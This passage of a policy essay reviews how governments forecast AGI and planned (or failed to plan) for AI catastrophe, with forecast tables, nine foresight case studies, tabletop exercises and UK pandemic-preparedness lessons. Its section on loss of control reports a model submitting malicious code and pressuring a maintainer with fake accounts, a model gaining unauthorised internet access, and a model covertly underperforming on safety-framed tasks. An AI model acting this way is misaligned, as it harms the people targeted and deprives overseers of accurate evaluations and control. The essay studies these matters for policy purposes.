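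White House officials also raised the possibility of "superstar-biased technological change", in which the gains go to an even smaller group than highly skilled workers. An economy where AI replaces programmers and a few companies own the AI would fit that description, but data on young workers cannot establish that this is happening.

### Errors of timing and errors of kind

A forecast can be wrong about when something will happen or about what will happen. Governments can correct a mistake about timing by watching for progress, but a mistake about what will happen also affects what they watch for.

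The White House was wrong about how AI could become general. In a footnote, officials wrote that each application seemed to need its own methods, which made it "infeasible" to turn a narrow system into a general one. Two years later, Bentley gave Members of the European Parliament similar advice, writing that every type of challenge requires a new design. Boucher thought that even steady improvement within the existing approach would probably fall short of human understanding and creativity.

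All three described existing AI fairly but assumed that generality would have to come from something other than existing methods. Developers achieved most of it by making one type of neural network much larger, training it on vast amounts of text, and then refining it with further training. Boucher could reply that teaching models to reason in steps and act as agents was itself a paradigm shift, and his claim was too vague to settle whether that counts.

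Bentley had made a stronger claim at the STOA workshop in 2017. According to Boucher and Lawrie, he thought AI would never have the general intelligence needed to pose a significant threat to humanity. Nobody can confirm that something will never happen, and no catastrophe has refuted his claim, but his main technical reason for it has proved wrong.

The White House's list of milestones partly made up for its mistake. One milestone was a single method that worked for many tasks, and an official could have recognised it in GPT-3 without knowing which theory of intelligence was right.

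Some forecasts instead expected too much of machines in the physical world. The most precise forecast in the White House report came from the Federal Aviation Administration, which expected more than 600,000 registered commercial drones by August 2017. There were about 110,000 at the end of that year. ESPAS did well on cars, since Waymo was running driverless taxis in five American metropolitan areas by the end of 2025.

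### Officials and experts on the date of AGI

Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed AI researchers in 2016, 2022 and 2023 about when unaided machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The public forecasting site Metaculus has collected forecasts about AGI since 2020, which Benjamin Todd traces in *Shrinking AGI timelines* (2025). Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, gives odds for "Minimal AGI", a system that can do the kinds of cognitive task people typically can. Digg reported his latest estimate in *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot* (November 2026).

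| Forecaster | Date of forecast | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| White House | October 2016 | "Very unlikely" by 2036 |
| AI researchers | 2016 | 50% by about 2061 |
| Metaculus | 2020 | About 50 years away |
| AI researchers | 2022 | 50% by about 2060 |
| AI researchers | 2023 | 50% by 2047 |
| Metaculus | Late 2024 | 50% by 2031 |
| Shane Legg | November 2026 | 65% before 2028 |

The definitions differ, so the rows are not directly comparable. For example, Metaculus's definition requires some skill with robots, and Legg's standard is lower than the White House's. But the researchers and the Metaculus forecasters have each moved their own dates much earlier.

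By the standards of 2016, White House officials were only slightly overconfident. The researchers surveyed that year gave a 10 per cent chance of human-level AI within nine years, so their combined estimate for 20 years must have been above 10 per cent. The survey came out the following year, so officials could not have read it. Industry leaders made similar forecasts. In December 2016 Mustafa Suleyman, another co-founder of DeepMind, said that general AI was at least a couple of decades away, according to Android Authority's *DeepMind CEO* (2016).

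However, the "consensus" of private-sector experts that the White House cited left out some people who turned out to matter. Legg had written on his blog in December 2011 that he saw no reason to change his forecast for human-level AGI, which was centred on 2028. The computer scientist Bill Hibbard argued in *White House OSTP Report Underestimates the Impact of AI* that the White House's underestimate was "driving weak recommendations about transparency and openness".

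Experts were also too cautious about particular tasks. In 2016 the median researcher expected AI to take about 43 years to produce theorems fit for the top mathematics journals, but it took roughly ten. In the 2022 tournament that Philip Tetlock ran with colleagues, the superforecasters gave AI a 2.3 per cent chance of winning a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the AI specialists gave it 8.6 per cent. Models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025.

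White House officials had recommended repeating expert surveys often enough to detect changes of opinion. This was good advice, but it would have given little warning before ChatGPT, because the median date researchers forecast hardly changed between 2016 and 2022, then moved 13 years closer in a single year. A government that relied on surveys would have learned of the change at about the same time as everyone else, so it also needed people to test the AI systems directly.

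Researchers' estimates of the danger changed much less. The median chance they gave to an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, was 5 per cent in all three surveys. Lord Strasburger told the Lords in January 2026 that a majority in the 2022 survey had put the chance of an outcome as bad as extinction at 10 per cent or more. On the general question, 48 per cent gave an answer that high, but the median answer to a separate question about losing control of AI was 10 per cent.

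### What one outcome can prove

If AGI arrives before 2036, the White House forecast will look poor, although "very unlikely" does not mean impossible. US intelligence analysts use the phrase for a probability of 5 to 20 per cent, and "unlikely" for 20 to 45 per cent. White House science officials did not have to follow that scale. If they meant something similar, they soon raised their estimate, because in December 2016 they described the same outcome over the same 20 years as "unlikely". Two of the officials, John Holdren and Megan Smith, signed both letters.

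If one forecaster gives AGI a 10 per cent chance by 2036 and another gives it 50 per cent, either outcome will be evidence about who was better calibrated, though not proof. If AGI arrives by then, the second forecaster will have given the actual outcome five times the probability that the first did. If it does not, the first will have given the actual outcome 1.8 times the probability that the second did (90 per cent against 50).

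By the same reasoning, little can be learned from the absence of a catastrophe. If the risk were spread evenly over time, both Ord's estimate for AI and the superforecasters' much lower one would imply a better than 99 per cent chance of getting through any five years safely, so five years without a catastrophe are almost equally likely on either view. They are even weaker evidence if the danger comes mainly from systems more capable than any that exist, as most people who worry about loss of control believe.

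Faulting planners in hindsight for leaving AI out of the 2020 British risk register can also be unfair, because no AI emergency occurred within the register's two-year horizon.

### Loss of control since 2025

No AI catastrophe of the kind described in the official documents has occurred, but smaller failures of control have. In July 2026, during a test by the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute says in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026) that no harm resulted. When its researchers replayed the scenario and told the model that the target was a real, unrelated person, it attacked just as often.

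Two months after that test, OpenAI paused the training of its most capable models for 11 days because one had gained limited access to the internet, as the company explains in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026).

In 2019 Boucher described the idea of an AI hiding its abilities as speculative. OpenAI's *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026) describes a milder form of this in GPT-6 Astra. The model completed about 16 per cent of the graded items in coding tasks framed as capabilities research, but only about 10 per cent when the same kind of work was framed as safety research, and it did not reveal that it was doing worse. This shows that test results can understate what a model is able to do, but it is not evidence of a plan to seize power, because the drop was associated with the model's ethical doubts and OpenAI did not find the exact cause.

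British officials had started to plan for loss of control before these incidents. In his annual speech in October 2025, MI5's director general, Ken McCallum, raised the risk that autonomous AI systems might evade human control. He said he was not forecasting "Hollywood movie scenarios", but that it would be "reckless to ignore" AI's potential to cause harm. A House of Lords Library briefing quotes the speech and describes a study of emergency preparedness that the government commissioned from RAND. In July 2025 RAND recommended an agreed definition of loss of control, criteria for detecting it, and procedures for raising the alarm and containing the system. It also said governments should consider making companies report such incidents.

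The briefing distinguishes active loss of control, in which a system undermines its operators, from a passive form in which people stop supervising it properly, perhaps because they trust it too much or it works too fast for them to follow. Boucher had anticipated the passive form well. His example was the 2009 Air France crash that killed 228 people, in which pilots who had relied on automated controls could not take over smoothly when those controls failed. He listed this under the challenges of existing AI, so his distinction between present and speculative dangers did not always lead him to overlook loss of control.

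Ministers now discuss the active form too. In a written answer in December 2025, Baroness Lloyd said that the possibility of AGI and superintelligence "must be taken seriously". The government's 2021 strategy had said much the same of AGI. By the time of her answer, the government also had the AI Security Institute to work on the problem. In the first of the January debates, Lord Leong told peers that the government was preparing for the possibility of rapid AI progress and that the institute had tested more than 30 advanced models. Three weeks later, Lloyd said that the institute gave priority to tracking abilities that could help AI evade human control. *Future Proof* had wanted the government to fund alignment research, and the institute now supports a £15 million programme in that field.

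American policy has been less consistent. In September 2026 Trump called fears that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax" (Associated Press, *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'...*, September 2026). By December, his administration had persuaded six companies to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors (Reuters, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, December 2026).

In the Lords, several peers wanted Britain to go further. Lord Hunt called for an international moratorium on superintelligence. Lord Markham replied that North Korea or terrorists might carry on in secret, and Lord Tarassenko thought a ban would be unenforceable. He preferred a consultation on regulating AGI. It would consider giving the AI Security Institute legal powers, because companies' participation in its model testing was voluntary.

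Baroness Harding offered a precedent for making rules early. In 1984, when scientists could keep human embryos alive in the laboratory for only a couple of days, Mary Warnock's committee proposed a 14-day limit on research with them. The limit lasted 40 years. An equivalent limit for AI would be harder to write because there is no agreed measure of how close a system is to escaping control.

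## Why catastrophic scenarios rarely reached policy

Before ChatGPT, no government set a limit on AI research comparable to the Warnock committee's 14-day rule for embryo research. Most official bodies that described an AI catastrophe could not require anyone to respond. The UK's risk registers were tied to planning duties but did not include AI. Weak early evidence partly explains this. But recognising a danger does not guarantee preparation. The UK prepared badly for a pandemic even though it had ranked one among its top risks for years.

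### The nine cases compared

In the table, a scenario counts as modelled if the writers gave it a mechanism or a probability, or if somebody rehearsed it in an exercise.

| Case | Author's standing | Time horizon | AI catastrophe named? | Modelled? | Who had to respond | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot-rights paper (2006) | Consultants working for a UK foresight unit | 21 to 50 years or more | No | No | Nobody | A public debate and workshops |
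| White House reports (2016) | Federal officials | 20 years or more | Yes, including extinction | Mechanism only | A subcommittee, with no deadline | Updated research plans; safety programmes on nearer problems |
| GAO and CRS (2017–2022) | Advisers to Congress | Mostly the near term | Barely: GAO listed "General AI" as a threat | Not in public | Nobody | An audit framework for existing AI |
| STOA essays (2018) | Outside experts | Decades to centuries | Yes | Mechanism only | Nobody | A briefing that called such scenarios speculative |
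| ESPAS report (2019) | EU foresight network | 2030 | Yes, in half a sentence | No | Nobody | Commission foresight reports that omitted it |
| *Global Trends 2040* (2021) | Senior US intelligence analysts | 2040 | Yes, in one sentence | No | Nobody | No further edition |
| *Our Common Agenda* (2021) | UN Secretary-General | None fixed | No, only technology "gone awry" | No | Nobody; governments could choose | A risk report, but no Emergency Platform |
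| UK risk registers (2008–2020) | UK government | Two or five years | No | No | A lead department for each listed risk | AI classed as a chronic risk from 2023 |
| *Future Proof* (2021) | Independent researchers | 100 years | Yes | Probability for all existential risks together | Nobody | Partial adoption in UK strategies |

Five of the nine clearly named an AI catastrophe, and three of those gave a mechanism or a probability. Only the White House both described the danger and had an official body that was supposed to watch for it.

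Nine cases are too few to prove what caused the inaction, especially as several of the writers relied on Bostrom's work and the same survey of experts. They can still show that an explanation is incomplete if one of them is a clear exception to it.

### Rehearsing an AI catastrophe

No government is known to have run an exercise on an AI catastrophe before 2023, although officials may have held one in secret. The nearest equivalent was Intelligence Rising, a role-playing game about a race to build advanced AI. Researchers in Oxford and Cambridge began developing the game in 2017. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) describes how it works and what players did.

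In the first tabletop version, teams represented two states and two technology companies. Each turn, they chose up to two policy actions and divided their research effort without knowing what the others had chosen. A facilitator then decided the results. Several teams often reached the most advanced AI at the same time. Races tended to split the players into national blocs, and the losing bloc often used military action to stop the winner from deploying its system. Government policy was usually slow and reactive.

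The three facilitators who reported these patterns also helped design the game, so the outcomes partly reflect their own expectations. Their client list is better evidence about governments. Of the 28 games they ran between September 2020 and December 2022, three were for AI companies and one was for an insurer. They identified no client as a government, though they described three only as "other". Cost was probably not the obstacle, since a game usually needed only 8 to 12 players.

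Official interest came later. In June 2024 the US cybersecurity agency, CISA, hosted what Axios' *Microsoft, OpenAI, Nvidia join feds for first AI attack simulation* (2024) called the first federal AI attack simulation. The four-hour exercise explored "threats we are seeing now", so it did not test a distant catastrophe either.

RAND has since run exercises on catastrophic AI scenarios. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four in which participants acted as the president's senior security advisers during a "robot insurgency". A second report with the same main title (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) describes ten exercises on an AI-generated virus, with senior government officials among the 119 participants.

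### Pandemics, a risk at the top of the list

Pandemic influenza had almost everything that AI lacked. It had been the top non-malicious risk on the UK's register since 2008, and the health department was responsible for it. All 38 local planning forums in England listed it on their registers, and the government had rehearsed its response. Even so, in her first report as chair of the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, *The resilience and preparedness of the United Kingdom*, Baroness Hallett (2024) concluded that the country was "ill prepared for dealing with a catastrophic emergency".

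The National Audit Office's *The government's preparedness for the COVID-19 pandemic* (2021) reports that a cross-government group reviewed the existing pandemic plans in February and March 2020 and judged that 82 per cent could not meet the demands of a real incident. Only 9 of 76 plans mostly or fully considered how to cope with losing suppliers or partners. Exercise Winter Willow had shown in 2007 that organisations needed to coordinate their plans better with those partners.

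The report on Exercise Cygnus, a 2016 simulation of an influenza pandemic, warned more directly that the UK's plans and capability were "currently not sufficient" for a severe pandemic. According to the BBC's *How the UK planned for the wrong pandemic*, the government had completed only eight of the report's 22 recommendations by June 2020. Brexit was one reason, because the Cabinet Office's emergency planning unit had assigned 56 of its 94 staff to prepare for leaving the EU without a deal.

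Officials had also chosen the wrong scenarios. In the 2017 register, they estimated that pandemic influenza could kill between 20,000 and 750,000 people, but that a new infectious disease could kill 100 at most. They therefore planned for influenza and for rare, very deadly infections such as Ebola. They had no specific plan for a disease that killed a smaller share of patients but spread widely through people without symptoms. The Cabinet Office told the auditors that scientists had thought such a disease less likely.

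Exercise Alice, a smaller exercise held in 2016, came closer to the Covid-19 pandemic. It simulated a large outbreak of MERS, which is caused by a coronavirus, and raised questions about quarantine, self-isolation and protective equipment. Yet an official whose job included pandemic preparedness told the UK Covid-19 Inquiry that nobody had discussed quarantine or contact tracing with her.

The preparations did help. After Cygnus, officials drafted a pandemic bill that became the basis for the Coronavirus Act, and hospitals used protective equipment from the influenza stockpile. If the UK had listed loss of control in 2020, it might similarly have gained some draft emergency powers and an exercise or two, which would have been useful but left it still far from prepared.

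### Did the evidence justify waiting?

Emergency planners rarely took up catastrophic AI scenarios mostly because no AI system then in existence could have caused the feared catastrophe. The robot-rights paper, the work of GAO and CRS, and the UK registers all support this explanation. By contrast, the UK published plans for severe space weather in 2015 and 2021, although the last storm on the most extreme scale was in 1859. Officials were willing to prepare for a very rare event when they had a physical record of one.

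*Future Proof* and the White House reports did not treat catastrophe as imminent, but they still called for governments to monitor progress and support research. Häggström's point that alignment might take decades was also a reason to start early. Governments could reasonably decline to rehearse an evacuation while the dates were uncertain, but they still had good reason to assign someone to follow the technology.

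Weak evidence does not seem to have been the only obstacle, because planning only partly caught up as AI improved. The AI Security Institute is one sign of progress, but in July 2026 the Cabinet Office still listed AI among longer-term challenges. Many pandemic plans were also inadequate, even though the evidence for that danger was strong.

### Did scoring methods filter AI out?

The UK registers support this explanation most clearly, because their short horizon excluded AI before anybody had to score it. *Preparing for Extreme Risks* (2021), a report by the House of Lords Select Committee on Risk Assessment and Risk Planning, found a "bias against low likelihood-high impact risks" in the system. Patrick Vallance, then the government's chief scientific adviser, told the committee, "If you take a two-year outlook, you get the wrong answer." Researchers at the Alan Turing Institute wanted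 officials to also assess a risk's "velocity", or how quickly it could go from unlikely to likely.

The impact score had a flaw that a longer horizon would not have fixed. John Beddington, a former chief scientific adviser, objected that officials averaged the scores for different kinds of harm. With seven kinds scored from 0 to 5, a disaster that scored 5 for deaths and 1 for everything else would average about 1.6. A disaster that scored 2 for everything would rank higher, although it might kill far fewer people.

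However, most of the nine cases involved no scoring. ESPAS and the US National Intelligence Council were free to explore an AI catastrophe at length but gave it a sentence or less. Other countries' methods also suggest that a better classification is not enough. The German risk researcher Ortwin Renn sorts risks into six classes, one of which, called Pythia, covers dangers whose likelihood and impact are both highly uncertain. Loss of control fits this class well. According to the Lords committee, Germany, the Netherlands and Switzerland use variations of his system. Swiss officials nevertheless left AI out of their 2020 assessment.

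### Did anybody own the risk?

One explanation is that nobody was responsible for acting on these scenarios. At the UN, nobody was once UNICRI had narrowed its work to crime and security. The White House reports also fit this explanation, since the duty to watch for milestones, unlike the study of jobs, had no deadline. In the UK, responsibility for an AI emergency would have been split between departments. A government review of February 2022, quoted by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, found that the lead-department system "can stall" in new kinds of crisis. Departments were sometimes reluctant to take responsibility, and the Cabinet Office was sometimes reluctant to give it up.

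Putting one department in charge of a risk does not ensure that others plan for it, as pandemics showed. The health department was in charge, but it could not order the Home Office to build health facilities at the border or make the Treasury plan support for businesses. Charlotte Pickles of the think tank Reform told the Lords committee that some other departments had done "almost no planning" for the consequences of a pandemic. The inquiry recommended abolishing the lead-department model for emergencies that affect the whole of government and putting the Cabinet Office in charge of preparing for them.

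A loss of control that disrupted payments and electricity would be an emergency of this kind. The science department has taken at least partial responsibility for the problem through its AI risk register, but the register has not yet led to a plan for councils and emergency services. The UK government has also created a single Cabinet committee for resilience, which could settle disputes between departments if ministers put AI on its agenda.

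### Did disclaimers let institutions avoid commitment?

Disclaimers let institutions publish views on AI without endorsing them. The best example is from STOA, the European Parliament's technology assessment panel, which published Häggström's warning beside Bentley's dismissal of it. The standard disclaimer meant that the Parliament did not have to choose between them. *Global Trends 2040*, the robot-rights paper and ESPAS's work had similar disclaimers.

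Yet disclaimers probably made such scenarios easier to publish. MEPs would have struggled to agree on an official text about superintelligence, but an outside expert's essay did not need their agreement. Institutions that wrote in their own names did not consistently take these scenarios more seriously. The White House described human extinction but gave it little weight, and GAO, which stands behind its assessments, hardly discussed the danger.

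Disclaimers made warnings easier to publish and to ignore, but removing the disclaimers would not have provided the money or staff to act on them. In the UK's 2021 AI strategy, for example, ministers acknowledged the risk in the government's own name and still set no budget or deadline.

### Did foresight have a route into budgets?

Catastrophic AI scenarios usually did not reach policy. The National Intelligence Council and the Congressional Research Service could not recommend spending, and even *Future Proof*, which included costs for its proposals, did not secure a stated budget for monitoring AI.

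Witnesses to the Lords committee explained why money for distant risks is scarce even inside government. David Spiegelhalter and Alexandra Freeman of Cambridge pointed out that any one major disaster is unlikely to happen during a particular government's term, so ministers gain little by preparing for it. The former Cabinet minister Oliver Letwin doubted that a resilience minister would help, because he thought no such minister could make the Chancellor "spend more on something that is not happening". The committee cited research that found reducing disaster risk saved about four times what it cost, but that figure is an average for disasters in general and a poor guide to the return on alignment research.

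The European Commission's Strategic Foresight Reports and the White House research plan count against this explanation. Both had a route to the people who set priorities, but the Commission's reports left out loss of control, and the safety programmes that followed the White House plan were on cars and security. Access to budget decisions helps only if the document covers the danger and a funder wants to work on it.

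The last two explanations account better for what happened to warnings after publication, while the short horizon and the state of the evidence explain more of why so many documents contained no warning.

### What makes foresight effective

Some governments have admired foresight systems, but proof that these systems work is harder to find. Singapore's government ties scenario planning to its strategy and budget cycle, and Finland's government must produce a report on the future, to which parliament responds. Both arrangements address a weakness in most of the nine cases, where nobody was required to respond. But neither country's experience shows what its policies would have been without foresight, and well-run governments may be more likely to invest in it.

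Simon Beard of Cambridge warned the Lords committee about the "hype" surrounding foresight. He said that good foresight work is transparent, open to challenge and draws on a diverse group of people. Meeting that standard improves the advice but doesn't oblige anyone to use it. *Global Trends 2040* met it fairly well but led to no known action on runaway AI.

In Britain's successful foresight work on flooding and obesity, the government turned the findings into a strategy, a step that seems to have been missing for catastrophic scenarios. The NAO likewise considered exercises effective for managing unlikely but serious risks, provided officials promptly acted on the lessons.

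The Cabinet Office's *Government response to Preparing for Extreme Risks* (2022) offered civil servants more foresight training but gave nobody new the power to make departments prepare for the risks. Officials accepted the call for better foresight skills and described a new module for senior civil servants and free quarterly courses. They also promised a study of how long-term trends might change existing risks or create new ones. On spending, they agreed only "with the principle of investing in resilience", and they put off a decision on an independent office to check the government's preparations.

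### The case for general resilience

The Lords committee concluded that "generalised resilience" was the right response to increasingly unpredictable risks. Its witnesses argued that very different disasters have similar consequences. Jim Hall, an Oxford engineer, told the committee that 40 per cent of the electricity failures his team had tested spread to other infrastructure. Planners can prepare for such failures without agreeing on which cause is most likely.

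Covid-19 is good evidence for this view. Letwin blamed "monomaniacal attention on pandemic flu". A country with spare hospital capacity and a healthier population would have coped better with almost any disease. Preparing for Brexit took staff away from other plans, but it also improved some departments' crisis skills, which helped in the pandemic.

But Exercise Alice shows the value of a specific scenario, because it raised questions about quarantine that a general plan for staff shortages or power cuts would not have. Besides general resilience, the committee also wanted a renewed strategy for biological threats, with a published plan for carrying it out.

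General preparations would limit the damage an AI system caused but would not stop the system. Several scientific advisers suggested using more than one scenario for each risk, which would let planners combine general preparations with plans for particular scenarios. For example, planners could compare a brief AI-related outage with a system that copies itself and resists deletion. They could use existing emergency plans for the damage common to both, then identify the extra powers and technical skills the second would require.
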